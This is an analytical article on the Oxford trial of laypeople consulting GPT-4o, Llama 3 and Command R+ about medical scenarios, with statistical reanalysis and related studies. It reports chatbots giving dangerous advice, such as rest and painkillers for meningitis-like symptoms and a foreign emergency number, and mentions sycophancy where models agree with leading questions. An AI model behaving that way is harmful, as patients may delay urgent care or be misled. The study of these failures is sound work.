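All three chatbot groups named a relevant condition less often than the control group, and the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (*P* < 0.001 for each). heise online reports 47% for the control group and at most 34.5% for the chatbot groups. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* gives less precise figures of "more than 40 percent" for the control group and an average of 35% for the chatbot groups.

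Bean and colleagues report the difference as an odds ratio. Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. If 47 out of 100 people in the control group name a relevant condition and 53 don't, their odds are 47/53, or 0.89. The control group's odds were 1.76 times those of the chatbot groups combined, so the chatbot users' odds were 0.89/1.76, or about 0.50. This means roughly 33.5% of chatbot users named a relevant condition.

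This fits the paper's upper limit of 34.5%, which is a good reason to trust heise online's 47%. If the control group had scored 41%, chatbot users would have scored 28% at the same odds ratio, well below the average that Science News reports.

The control group was about 40% more likely than the chatbot users to name a relevant condition (47% against 33.5%). The 1.76 is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean 76% more likely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.45 to 2.13. With the control group at 47%, this would put the chatbot users somewhere between 29% and 38%, still below the control group even at the upper end.

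The control group also named more relevant conditions per response than the chatbot users did. It averaged between 0.55 and 0.67 (again a 95% interval), compared with 0.42 to 0.54 for GPT-4o users, the best of the chatbot groups, and 0.34 to 0.43 for Command R+ users. Some of the gap could come from control participants writing longer lists, because the scoring credits any single match. The article gives an average of 1.33 conditions per answer but doesn't break it down by group, so this explanation can't be checked.

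The control group was also better at naming red-flag conditions. Bean and colleagues write that it was 1.57 times "more likely" to name one (interval 1.28 to 1.92). This figure comes right after the odds ratio of 1.76 in the paper and is probably an odds ratio too. If so, the control group was less than 1.57 times as likely to name one. For example, if 25% of chatbot users had named a red-flag condition, an odds ratio of 1.57 would put the control group at about 34%, which is 1.4 times as high.

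The control group recognised more of the possible causes, including the dangerous ones, but chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users. Naming a condition may do little to help a layperson decide where to go, as Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel assumed when they left diagnosis out of their review. Or it may help, but the chatbots made up for their users recognising fewer causes by telling them directly to see a doctor or go to hospital. Comparing the groups can't show which explanation is right, because both would produce the same scores.

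### "No better", "worse" and "equally good"

Reports of the trial often merge three claims that need different evidence.

The paper's abstract describes both outcomes as "no better than the control group". Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) and the publisher's press release in Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* repeat the phrase for both outcomes. The phrase is true of both, but it understates the result for conditions, which chatbot users were significantly worse at identifying.

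The phrase has also misled people. DHInsights' *Are AI chatbots worth it when patients aren’t getting the right answers?* (2026) reports that neither outcome differed statistically from the control group's, then reports in the next paragraph that the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition. These statements contradict each other, and the second is correct.

On their research group's website, Bean and colleagues write that "people are better off not using chatbots". The trial supports this for naming what might be wrong, but not for choosing the right service, where the small gaps in accuracy could easily be chance. The Oxford press release is more careful on this point, saying that chatbot users "did not make better decisions".

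"Equally good" is the hardest of the three to establish. heise online reports that all groups "performed equally" on the level of care. Their scores were close, but the trial was set up to detect a difference, and failing to detect one is weaker evidence than showing that there is none. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, points out that conventional *P* values can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in favour of it. A high *P* value can mean that the effect is absent or that the study was too small to detect it.

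A confidence interval shows how large an unseen effect could be. For two groups of 600 with accuracy near 43%, the 95% margin on the difference is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.43 × 0.57 / 600) ≈ 0.056

The margin of error is 5.6 percentage points in either direction. For Llama 3, the gap was 1.7 points, so the interval runs from a 7.3-point lead for the group that did better to a 3.9-point lead for the other. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit from any of the three chatbots, such as an improvement of 15 points. But a gain or loss of three points is still possible, which would be 30,000 decisions among a million people deciding what to do about a symptom.

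Combining the three chatbot groups narrows the margin of error only to about 4.6 points, because the control group still has only 600 responses. The result would also be an average across the three chatbots, which could hide a benefit from one and harm from another.

Researchers who want to show that two things are equally good can use an equivalence test, which, as *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains, checks whether any difference is too small to matter in practice. They decide how large a difference would matter, say five percentage points. In the usual version of the test, they then check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that limit. Here the 90% margin of error is about 4.7 points. Adding it to the gaps in the table puts the far end of the interval at 5.2 points for Command R+, 5.9 for GPT-4o and 6.4 for Llama 3, so none of the chatbots would pass with a five-point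 limit.

All three would pass an equivalence test if the limit were seven points. Researchers should therefore set the limit before they see the data, because choosing it afterwards would let them choose the conclusion. *Negative and neutral results matter in abdominal wall surgery* makes the related point that claims of equivalence need a study designed to test them. Bean and colleagues report no equivalence test and don't claim equivalence. They say that the differences "were not statistically significant", which is all the evidence supports.

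### Two responses per person and ten scenarios

Most participants gave two responses, which are not fully independent. If the correlation between them were 0.2, the margin of error would grow only slightly, from 5.6 points to about 6.1.

Having only ten scenarios is a bigger limitation, though how much it matters depends on the question. It adds no uncertainty about whether chatbots helped on average with these ten cases, because every group faced the same ten. Comparing the groups scenario by scenario could even narrow the margin of error slightly, by correcting for one group getting more of the easy cases by chance.

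Most readers want to know about medical problems in general, though, and a chatbot might help with some conditions and hinder with others. Suppose its effect varied between conditions with a standard deviation of ten points. The average effect over ten randomly chosen scenarios would then have an extra standard error of 10/√10, or about 3.2 points. The existing standard error, from the limited number of responses, is about 2.9 points. Together they give:

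√(2.9² + 3.2²) ≈ 4.3 points

The 95% margin would then be more than eight points instead of 5.6. Recruiting more people would shrink only the 2.9, so even with a million participants, the choice of scenarios would leave a margin of about six points. The scenarios aren't a random sample of the complaints people take to doctors, so even the wider margin may be too narrow for rarer or vaguer ones.

An average near zero can also hide effects that cancel out. A chatbot that raised accuracy by 15 points on five scenarios and lowered it by 15 on the other five would show no average effect. Each group gave only about 60 responses per scenario, so the margin of error for a single scenario is about 18 points. The trial therefore can't establish, for example, that a chatbot helps with kidney stones but not with colds, unless the effect is very large.

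The result for conditions is much more reliable. The control group led by 13.5 points, 47% to 33.5%. If the effect varied between conditions as much as in the example above, the margin of error would be about eight points, and the control group would still be clearly ahead.

### Too little urgency in every group

Participants in all four groups tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had (*P* < 0.001 for each). The mix of urgent and minor cases could explain part of this tendency, but it can't explain differences between the groups, because the control group judged the same cases.

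In the Oxford press release, Rebecca Payne warned that asking an LLM about symptoms can be dangerous, partly because it may fail "to recognise when urgent help is needed". There were clear examples of this in the trial. But people using search engines and the NHS website also underestimated urgency, so the trial doesn't show that chatbot users were more likely than others to do so in an emergency.

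Chatbot users chose slightly more urgent care than the control group. The effect size *f*, where 0.5 means no difference, was 0.536 for GPT-4o, 0.529 for Llama 3 and 0.514 for Command R+. If each GPT-4o user's response is paired with each control participant's, the share of pairs in which the GPT-4o user chose more urgent care is about 7 percentage points larger than the share in which the control participant did.

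The *P* value for GPT-4o was 0.023, below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. (The values for Llama 3 and Command R+ were 0.072 and 0.366.) But the researchers made three comparisons, and each adds another chance of a false positive. With three independent tests and no real effects, the chance that at least one *P* value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

The Bonferroni adjustment, a common remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With three tests, the threshold becomes 0.0167, so a *P* value of 0.023 is no longer significant. Bean and colleagues used this adjustment for some of their survey results. They label the *P* values for urgency as unadjusted and count none of the three as significant.

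That is a reasonable decision, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o had no effect on urgency, just as the groups' similar accuracy doesn't prove them equally good. People using each of the three chatbots tended to choose more urgent care than the control group, which hints at a small effect. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three comparisons use the same control group. If that group's 600 responses happened to be unusually low in urgency, every chatbot would seem to make people more cautious.

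### Whether chatbots would flood emergency services

Bean and colleagues report no significant evidence that chatbot users judged their cases to be more urgent than the control group did. They raise the concern that hospitals could be overwhelmed if millions of people followed overly cautious advice from chatbots. Companies that make chatbots have a reason to favor such advice, since telling someone to see a doctor is safer for the company than telling them to stay at home.

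The trial gives little support to the fear that the three models it tested would cause a flood of patients. People were choosing too little care on average, so a small shift towards more care could even be an improvement, depending on whose choices changed. Someone with a cold who goes to a GP instead of staying in bed takes up an appointment they don't need. Someone with a suspected brain bleed who makes the same change is a little safer, although the trial's accuracy score counts both of that person's choices as wrong.

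Small shifts could still matter to a health service. If chatbots raised the share of people choosing A&E by two percentage points, that would mean 20,000 extra visits for every million people who asked a chatbot, and a trial of this size would probably miss the increase.

The trial gave every participant a medical problem and had them decide what to do about it, so it also couldn't show whether chatbots lead people to ask about symptoms they would otherwise ignore. At home, many people never look up a mild symptom. If chatbots make asking so easy that more people start worrying about such symptoms, demand for care could rise even if the chatbots' advice is no more cautious than a search engine's. Detecting that would require data on how many people seek care as chatbot use grows. Bean and colleagues recommend something close to this, calling for health services' workload to be "closely monitored".

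## The gap between a chatbot alone and a chatbot with a user

Bean and colleagues also gave the ten scenarios directly to the three models. A model's standalone accuracy is the share of correct answers it gave in this test. Its assisted accuracy is the share of correct answers people gave after consulting it.

For the standalone test, the researchers gave each model the full text of a scenario and the same two questions put to participants. They asked each question in a separate prompt because, in early tests, the models were more likely to give an answer outside the five levels of care when asked both at once. The prompts contained no worked examples. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the researchers collected 60 responses per model for each scenario, for a total of 600 per model, the same number of responses as in each group of participants.

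| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The 600 responses cover only ten scenarios, so they provide less information than responses to 600 different scenarios would. If a model gave the same answer every time it received a particular case, 60 responses to that case would provide no more information than one. Llama 3's 48.8% could mean that it was right about half the time on every case, or that it was nearly always right on five cases and nearly always wrong on the other five. If the latter were true, replacing one scenario could change its score by ten points.

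### A large gap on conditions and a small one on the level of care

The models alone identified relevant conditions more often than their users did, by an average of 60 percentage points. For choosing the right level of care, the average gap was about 12 points, but it varied a lot between models. It was at least 20 points for GPT-4o and at least 11 for Command R+. For Llama 3, the test statistic implies a gap of four to five points, which could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.118).

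If every participant had simply copied the model's answer, their score on identifying conditions would have risen from about a third to about 95%, closing more than nine-tenths of the gap to a perfect score. Their score on choosing the level of care would have risen from about 44% to 56%, closing only about a fifth of the gap.

Without a user, the chatbots usually identified the right conditions but were less reliable on the level of care, which determines whether a patient is safe. A patient who followed their advice exactly would have gone against the doctors who set the answers nearly half the time, though some of those disagreements may have been reasonable. The usual summary of the trial, that the chatbots had the right answers and people failed to get them out, therefore holds for the conditions but not for the level of care.

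Llama 3 was the best of the three chatbots at naming a relevant condition, which it did in about 595 of its 600 responses, but the worst at choosing the right level of care, which it got wrong in just over half. Under the trial's rules, a list that contains both cluster headache and a bleed around the brain counts as correct, but it doesn't show where the student from the cinema should go for care.

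Llama 3's weak score also limits what its users' results can show about conversations. Across the trial, participants chose the right level of care 43.0% of the time. If everyone in the Llama 3 group had copied its answers perfectly, they would have scored only about six percentage points higher than that. The trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably, so even perfect communication with Llama 3 might have appeared to give no benefit.

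Part of the gap in identifying conditions comes from the lenient scoring, which favours long answers, and the comparison doesn't adjust for length. Scoring only the first one or two conditions each model named would have been fairer to the humans and would probably have narrowed the gap, though it's hard to believe the gap would have disappeared.

### Whether "the model knew"

A commentary in BJGP Life, the online magazine of the *British Journal of General Practice*, describes the breakdown as "not simply a failure of knowledge" but "a failure of communication between human and machine". On this view, the knowledge must have been lost in the conversation, because the models had it and their users ended up without it.

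Within the trial, this holds up well for identifying conditions. Participants had the same text as the models, and anyone who typed in the whole scenario and both questions would have roughly repeated the standalone test. A relevant condition came up in only about seven out of ten conversations, so some of the accuracy was lost before users had a correct suggestion to accept or ignore.

The results for chatbots tested without users are weaker evidence about people at home, because doctors had revised the scenarios until they were clear. The models had to sort through some irrelevant details, but the scenarios gave them every fact they needed.

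A doctor would ordinarily have to interview a patient to get the information in a case description like those used in the trial. Several doctors had, in effect, already done that interview for the models tested alone, so the models' 94.9% score measures how well they can name conditions once someone has taken a good history. A person with a headache who hasn't noticed that her neck is stiff can't report it, however well she and the chatbot communicate. The models' standalone accuracy is a reasonable estimate of what the trial's participants could have got from them, but it probably overestimates what a sick person could get.

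The standalone test also asked the model the trial's two questions word for word. In a conversation, the model responded to whatever the user typed, which might not include either question.

### Doctors who had the same kind of help

Bean and colleagues pointed to two earlier findings that doctors, too, do worse with AI than the AI does by itself. If that is right, laypeople's lack of medical knowledge can't fully explain the gap.

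*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 50 US physicians in late 2023. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

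In this trial too, the chatbot "alone" had some human help. Clinicians had selected and summarised the facts of each case, so Goh and colleagues warn that their trial didn't test interviewing a patient or collecting information. The researchers had also refined the prompt they gave GPT-4, whereas the physicians had to write their own. Poor prompting could explain why the physicians gained so little, and so could a habit of sticking with their first idea. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

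The results were quite different when the task was to decide what to do for a patient. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), which Bean and colleagues cite for the comparison between assisted physicians and the AI alone, also reports scores on five such management cases from an earlier trial. Physicians scored a median of 34% with conventional sources and 41% with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone scored 42%. Another review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, puts the benefit in that trial at 6.5 points, with physicians taking about two extra minutes per case.

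The Oxford trial showed the same pattern. People using the model fell far short of it where it was nearly perfect, but came close where it was mediocre. The size of the gap depends on how good the model is as well as on how well people use it. When Brodeur and colleagues gave the five management cases to o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model, it scored 86%. The same physicians' unchanged scores were 45 points lower. *Calibrated Reliance* cautions that the diagnostic and management trials also differed in their tasks, information and scoring, so the model's ability may not be the only reason for the contrast.

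The other earlier finding came from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first issued in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays. For some readings, the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, or both. The AI was an image classifier, not an LLM, and the radiologists did not converse with it. Its estimates were closer to the combined opinion of five senior specialists than those of 78% of the radiologists.

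Seeing the clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, but seeing the AI's estimates didn't, on average. They adjusted their assessments towards the AI's, but not far enough. They also treated its estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray, so they counted some of the same evidence twice. Confident AI estimates improved their readings, but uncertain ones made them worse. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

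### The trials of 2026

More recent trials with doctors have gone better. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), reused the six cases and the scoring from Goh's trial with 70 other physicians. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, then list where its reasoning agreed and disagreed with the physician's. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who wrote their own answers first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after. For the AI alone, the abstract reports a score of 90% and the results section reports 87%. The difference between assisted physicians and the AI alone was not significant, though the AI's score rests on only 30 responses.

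The 75% comes from physicians' own first answers, so some of the improvement to 82% could be due to taking a second look at the case. A second look can't explain the 85%, because those physicians saw the AI's analysis from the start. Everett and colleagues attribute their better results than Goh's trial to the tool's design. They also note that fewer of their participants were new to generative AI, which may have helped. The physicians pasted in the complete case, so the tool didn't have to draw out the facts by asking questions.

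In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), the AI's advice was fixed beforehand, and doctors didn't have to type anything to get it. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, could give up to three diagnoses per case. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

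Doctors in the AI group answered once before seeing GPT-5's suggestions, so the researchers could check whether they adopted correct ones. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong, even though the correct diagnosis was on the screen. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion. So a gap of 20 points can arise even if nobody leaves out a symptom and the person receiving the advice is a specialist. Better descriptions of symptoms would therefore not necessarily have closed the gap in identifying conditions in the Oxford trial.

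How the AI presents its advice seems to matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, physicians who received a list of possible diagnoses did only 2.5 points better than physicians with no advice, a difference that chance could explain. Such a list is also a natural way for a chatbot to answer a question about symptoms.

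People using a chatbot can sometimes be more accurate than the chatbot alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on three cases. Those with GPT-4o and traditional resources put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those with traditional resources only, and they also did better than GPT-4o alone. A person can improve on the model only if the two make different mistakes and the person recognises some of the model's. Three cases are too few to show how often people do this.

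Reviews that pool such studies find an average benefit but wide variation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies of clinicians using LLMs. Only two could be combined for overall scores on diagnosis and management, and these showed an average gain of 4.9 points. A further study's result would probably fall between 32 points worse and 41 points better, a range too wide to predict anything. Clinicians with AI did not consistently beat the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a broader analysis of 52 studies in which people and AI worked together in healthcare. These teams outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone less often than researchers had expected. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, warn that publication bias remains a substantial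 risk in this literature. If studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published, the average gain will look too large.

### What is unusual about the Oxford result

People using an AI therefore often do worse than the AI alone, even when they are specialists. The Oxford chatbot users also did worse than people without the AI when naming conditions, which is more unusual. None of these trials with doctors or medical students found that AI users did significantly worse than those without it.

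One possible reason is that the Oxford participants were meant to use a chatbot in place of their usual sources. The physicians in Goh's trial and the rheumatology students had the AI in addition to theirs, so a poor reply did little more than waste their time. In the kidney trial, the control group had no other sources, which made it easier for the AI to show a benefit. The Oxford control group had the NHS website, so a participant who stopped at a vague answer from Llama 3 had given up a good source for it.

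Most of the trials with doctors also used written cases, and success on those may not carry over to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors, worked with or without an LLM. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the other, and the difference was not significant after statistical adjustment. So few treatments failed in either group that even good advice could not have lowered the rate by much.

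In nearly all the written-case studies, the AI received the complete case. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to the problem the Oxford participants faced. Its AI assistant listened to consultations between doctors and simulated patients but never saw the written case. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their three guesses in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The study involved only 13 doctors, who could use no other aids, and the authors' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant. But it suggests that an AI can be useful without a prepared case if the person asking the questions knows what to ask, whereas in the Oxford trial the person deciding what to mention usually had no medical training.

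## What users told the chatbots and what they were told back

In about three out of ten conversations, the chatbot never mentioned a relevant condition. Bean and colleagues report that GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. When given the full scenario directly, each model named a relevant condition more than 90% of the time.

The researchers had GPT-4o list the conditions mentioned in each conversation. The count was generous because, as with participants' answers, a single match with the doctors' list was enough. The researchers take the shortfall as a sign that users and models failed to exchange necessary information about the case. That is probably the main reason, though some users may have asked where to go for care without asking what was wrong.

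### A puzzle in the sample size

The margins of error for these rates are ±6.2 points for GPT-4o, ±6.1 for Llama 3 and ±5.7 for Command R+. The chart's caption gives 600 conversations per model, but for GPT-4o a sample of that size would give a much smaller margin:

1.96 × √(0.657 × 0.343 / 600) ≈ 0.038

That is 3.8 points, and the same calculation gives margins of about 3.8 for Llama 3 and 3.5 for Command R+. The printed margins fit a sample of roughly 230 conversations per model, and the paper doesn't explain why. The researchers may have analysed only some of the conversations, or the margins or the caption may contain a mistake. Repeated responses from the same people can't explain the printed margins, because even if everyone's two conversations had turned out identically, GPT-4o's margin would have grown only to about 5.4 points.

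The drop from standalone accuracy is between 18 and 32 points, which is too large to be due to chance with either sample size. Comparisons between the chatbots are less certain. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition 7.5 points more often than GPT-4o. That lead would be fairly convincing with 600 conversations per chatbot, where the margin of error on the difference would be about five points, but it could be chance with 230, where the margin would be more than eight.

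### What users left out

To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations, choosing one at random for each combination of model and scenario. They recorded whether the first message contained enough information to identify the condition, whether the user had supplied enough by the end, how accurate the chatbot's suggestions were, and whether the user followed them.

In 16 of the 30 conversations, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked, and in the other nine the user never did. Because the sample is small, the true share of conversations with incomplete first messages could plausibly be from 36% to 70%.

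The Star reports that "about half the time, mistakes appeared to be the result of user error". The count doesn't show this, because the 16 conversations are ones that began with partial information, and the paper doesn't report how many of them ended in a wrong answer. It is also odd to call a partial opening an error. Adam Mahdi told Science News that people tend to give information slowly, and patients do the same with doctors. A GP who hears "I've got a terrible headache" asks questions to get the rest. The nine conversations in which no more symptoms emerged are therefore more worrying than the 16 incomplete openings.

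Several users also narrowed the conversation by relying mainly on closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" A chatbot can answer that question accurately without mentioning the condition that matters. One user seems to have deliberately withheld information and then used it to check the chatbot's suggestions, a clever test that left the chatbot with less to base a diagnosis on.

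*What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health conversations between chatbots and the public, describes similar habits among real users. Some gave incomplete context or asked leading questions, which can induce sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whatever the user seems to believe.

### The gallstones conversation

In the paper's example of missing information, a participant asked Command R+ about the gallstones scenario. VentureBeat quotes the message, which describes "severe stomach pains lasting up to an hour" that can cause vomiting and seem to follow a takeaway meal. Command R+ suggested indigestion, or "indigestion or reflux" according to the Australian news agency AAP. The participant then gave indigestion as the answer.

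Bean and colleagues point out that the user left out the location, severity and frequency of the pain, all of which may suggest gallstones. The location is probably the most serious omission, because gallstone pain is typically in the upper right of the abdomen, while "stomach pains" could be almost anywhere between the ribs and the hips. The message does contain the word "severe", so perhaps the researchers wanted a fuller description of how bad the pain was.

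The message described severe attacks of pain that lasted up to an hour, caused vomiting and followed a takeaway, which is often greasy. Those details should make a doctor at least consider gallstones. The user could have said more, but Command R+ could also have mentioned gallstones as a possibility or asked where the pain was.

### Errors that began with the chatbot

Other conversations went wrong even though the user had made no obvious mistake. In two cases, the chatbot's first response was correct, but it added wrong suggestions after the user gave more details, so telling a chatbot more did not always improve its advice.

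In two others, the chatbot wrote almost entirely about one term in the user's message that wasn't central to the case. The terms were "pre-eclampsia", a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure, and "Saudi Arabia". The scenarios deliberately included unnecessary details. Users who don't know which details matter may reasonably pass them all on, and a good listener would set most of them aside.

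One chatbot recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number. The participants lived in the UK, where the number is 999. The model may have had no information about the user's location, but it could have requested it or recommended calling the local emergency number. Most British adults would notice this mistake, but they would be less likely to notice a wrong diagnosis.

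Users sometimes corrected the chatbots. In one conversation about renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the user redirected it and reached a correct conclusion. The paper cites this as evidence that people without medical training can manage a chatbot's mistakes in some cases, but it doesn't estimate how often they do.

### Two headaches and opposite advice

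In the trial's best-known example, two participants asked GPT-4o about the student with bleeding around the brain. Both mentioned a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one that it might be a migraine or tension headache and suggested a dark room, fluids and painkillers. It told the other to seek emergency care because the cause could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

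Bean and colleagues call this "an extreme case" of inconsistent responses to similar messages. Bean told the New York Times that "very, very small words make very big differences". Mahdi told Science News that nobody knows why the change in wording had such an effect.

But the messages differed in a medically important way. The participant who received the right advice wrote, "I have suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and then repeated that it came on suddenly. The other wrote only of "a terrible headache". Sudden onset is a sign of bleeding around the brain, so it would have made a doctor more worried too. This difference is noted in the caption under the transcripts. The participant who mentioned the sudden onset also reported being unable to concentrate and asked what action to take, so the wording differed in several ways.

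The pair is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o was unstable. The researchers could have tested this by sending each message many times to see whether the advice changed, or by adding only the word "suddenly" to the milder message. The paper reports neither test for these messages. At least one of the two conversations must also have come from outside the random sample of 30, which included only one GPT-4o conversation per scenario. The researchers picked the pair as a striking example, so it doesn't show how often such contradictions occur.

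Even without the missing word, the user's description of a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light suggested meningitis, which needs emergency treatment. GPT-4o's advice to rest in a dark room was therefore dangerous. The model was evidently able to connect these symptoms with meningitis, because it did so in its reply to the other participant.

The user left out an important detail, and GPT-4o underrated the symptoms it was given and suggested painkillers without asking any questions. Asking "Did it come on suddenly?" would have been enough to recover the missing detail, since the user had the answer on screen in the scenario. Of these three mistakes, the failure to ask seems the most useful to fix, because asking questions would also have helped the gallstones user.

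Bean and colleagues seem to have changed their emphasis. The Decoder quotes an earlier version of the paper, in which they expected that a medical chatbot for the public would need to be "proactive in managing and requesting information". In the published version, they instead expect that LLMs "will first need to be made more consistent", though they still say that chatbots for patients will need skills similar to those doctors use in interviews. Consistency alone wouldn't have helped with the gallstones, because a consistent model could give the same wrong answer to everyone who sent that message.

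### How doctors get the missing facts

Doctors call this interview taking a history. They usually let the patient describe the problem, then ask about anything the patient left out: where the symptom is, when and how it began, how bad it is, whether it is getting worse, and what else has changed. They also ask about long-term illnesses, medicines and other background that a patient may not connect with the symptom.

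A transcript that a user named TiagoAdriano uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, illustrates the first steps of a consultation. The upload doesn't give the source of the conversation, so it serves only as an example. A patient reports "a pain in my belly". The doctor knows that the location matters and asks where exactly, so the patient doesn't need to know to mention it. The pain is high up on the right side. The doctor then asks what kind of pain it is, whether it spreads and how bad it is from 1 to 10.

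Doctors can often reach the right diagnosis by asking good questions, before any examination or test. Hampton and colleagues (1975) studied 80 new patients at outpatient clinics. In 66 of them, the diagnosis the doctor made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the one finally accepted. Another doctor had already seen and referred these patients, so the figure may not apply to someone describing a symptom for the first time.

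Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead medical practitioner, told Blackburn for *Bot-ched advice* (2025) that "knowledge alone isn't enough to get through medical school", because every trainee has to engage with real patients. Nathalie Volkheimer, a user experience specialist at the University of North Carolina, told VentureBeat that patients omit things because they don't know what is relevant, or lie because they are embarrassed, which is partly why clinicians learn to ask questions in a particular, rather repetitive way.

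Opinions differ on who should do this work when the adviser is a chatbot. Bean told the New York Times that users shouldn't have to craft the perfect question and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, argues for teaching the public how to use commercial AI tools. People can learn to say where a pain is and when it started, but they can't learn in advance every fact that might matter for every illness, and someone who is frightened or vomiting may not remember the lesson.

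### The "preformulation gap"

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) coin the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's vague or misleading first message and a problem that a clinician could act on. Most tests of medical LLMs start after someone has closed this gap by writing a clear case, so a high score doesn't show that a chatbot can close it.

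They wrote four cases that open with short, harmless-sounding or incomplete messages, with spelling mistakes. One patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and reveals only later thirst, a "sugar problem", a skipped injection, abdominal pain and strange breathing. Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The other three cases involve chest pain, upper abdominal pain, and a sore leg that could be a blood clot.

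In July 2026, the researchers sent these messages to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They ran each case on each model twice, with and without a short instruction. The instruction tells the model to start by asking the few questions whose answers would most affect how urgent the problem seems. These cover the patient's age, the location and severity of the symptom, when it started, how it has changed, and any danger signs. The model must not suggest home care or possible causes until it has asked them. It must also say whether the patient's plans are safe, recommend a suitable level of care, and write a summary that the patient can read to a clinician.

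| What the researchers counted | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| First reply asked at least three questions relevant to urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Model corrected an unsafe plan, such as going to sleep | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Conversation contained a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

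Most of the models asked questions even without the instruction, but often after giving advice in the same message. A patient who reads several paragraphs about fluids and bland food may stop before reaching the questions. The exception was the chest-pain case, where all three models began with emergency warning signs and questions, presumably because chest pain sounds alarming from the start. The models were most likely to give premature advice when the patient's first message sounded harmless.

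The instruction helped much less in uncovering the decisive fact. In the table's tests, the patient's messages followed a fixed script, so the diabetes came out whether or not the model asked about it. For the vomiting and leg cases, Hua and colleagues therefore ran another test in which an LLM played the patient and revealed medical facts only when asked. The long car ride that raised the risk of a clot came up in all six conversations about the leg. In the vomiting conversations, diabetes came up in one of three without the instruction and in none of the three with it, until the patient volunteered the skipped insulin.

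The difference between one run out of three and none is too small to show that the instruction made things worse, but it does show that a model can ask questions first and still miss the one that matters. The instruction's wording may be partly responsible. It lists location, severity and timing, which would have covered the gaps in the gallstones and headache messages, but not long-term illnesses or medicines. Adding those might help with diabetes, but the list would still leave out a fact that is decisive for some other patient.

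The experiment is small, with 12 results in each condition from four cases. The researchers judged the transcripts themselves, without blinding. They included no clearly harmless cases, so they couldn't tell whether the instruction would lead to tiresome questioning or needless referrals for minor complaints. They also had no doctors answer the same messages for comparison. Once the conversation included the dangerous facts, the models usually recommended suitably cautious care with or without the instruction.

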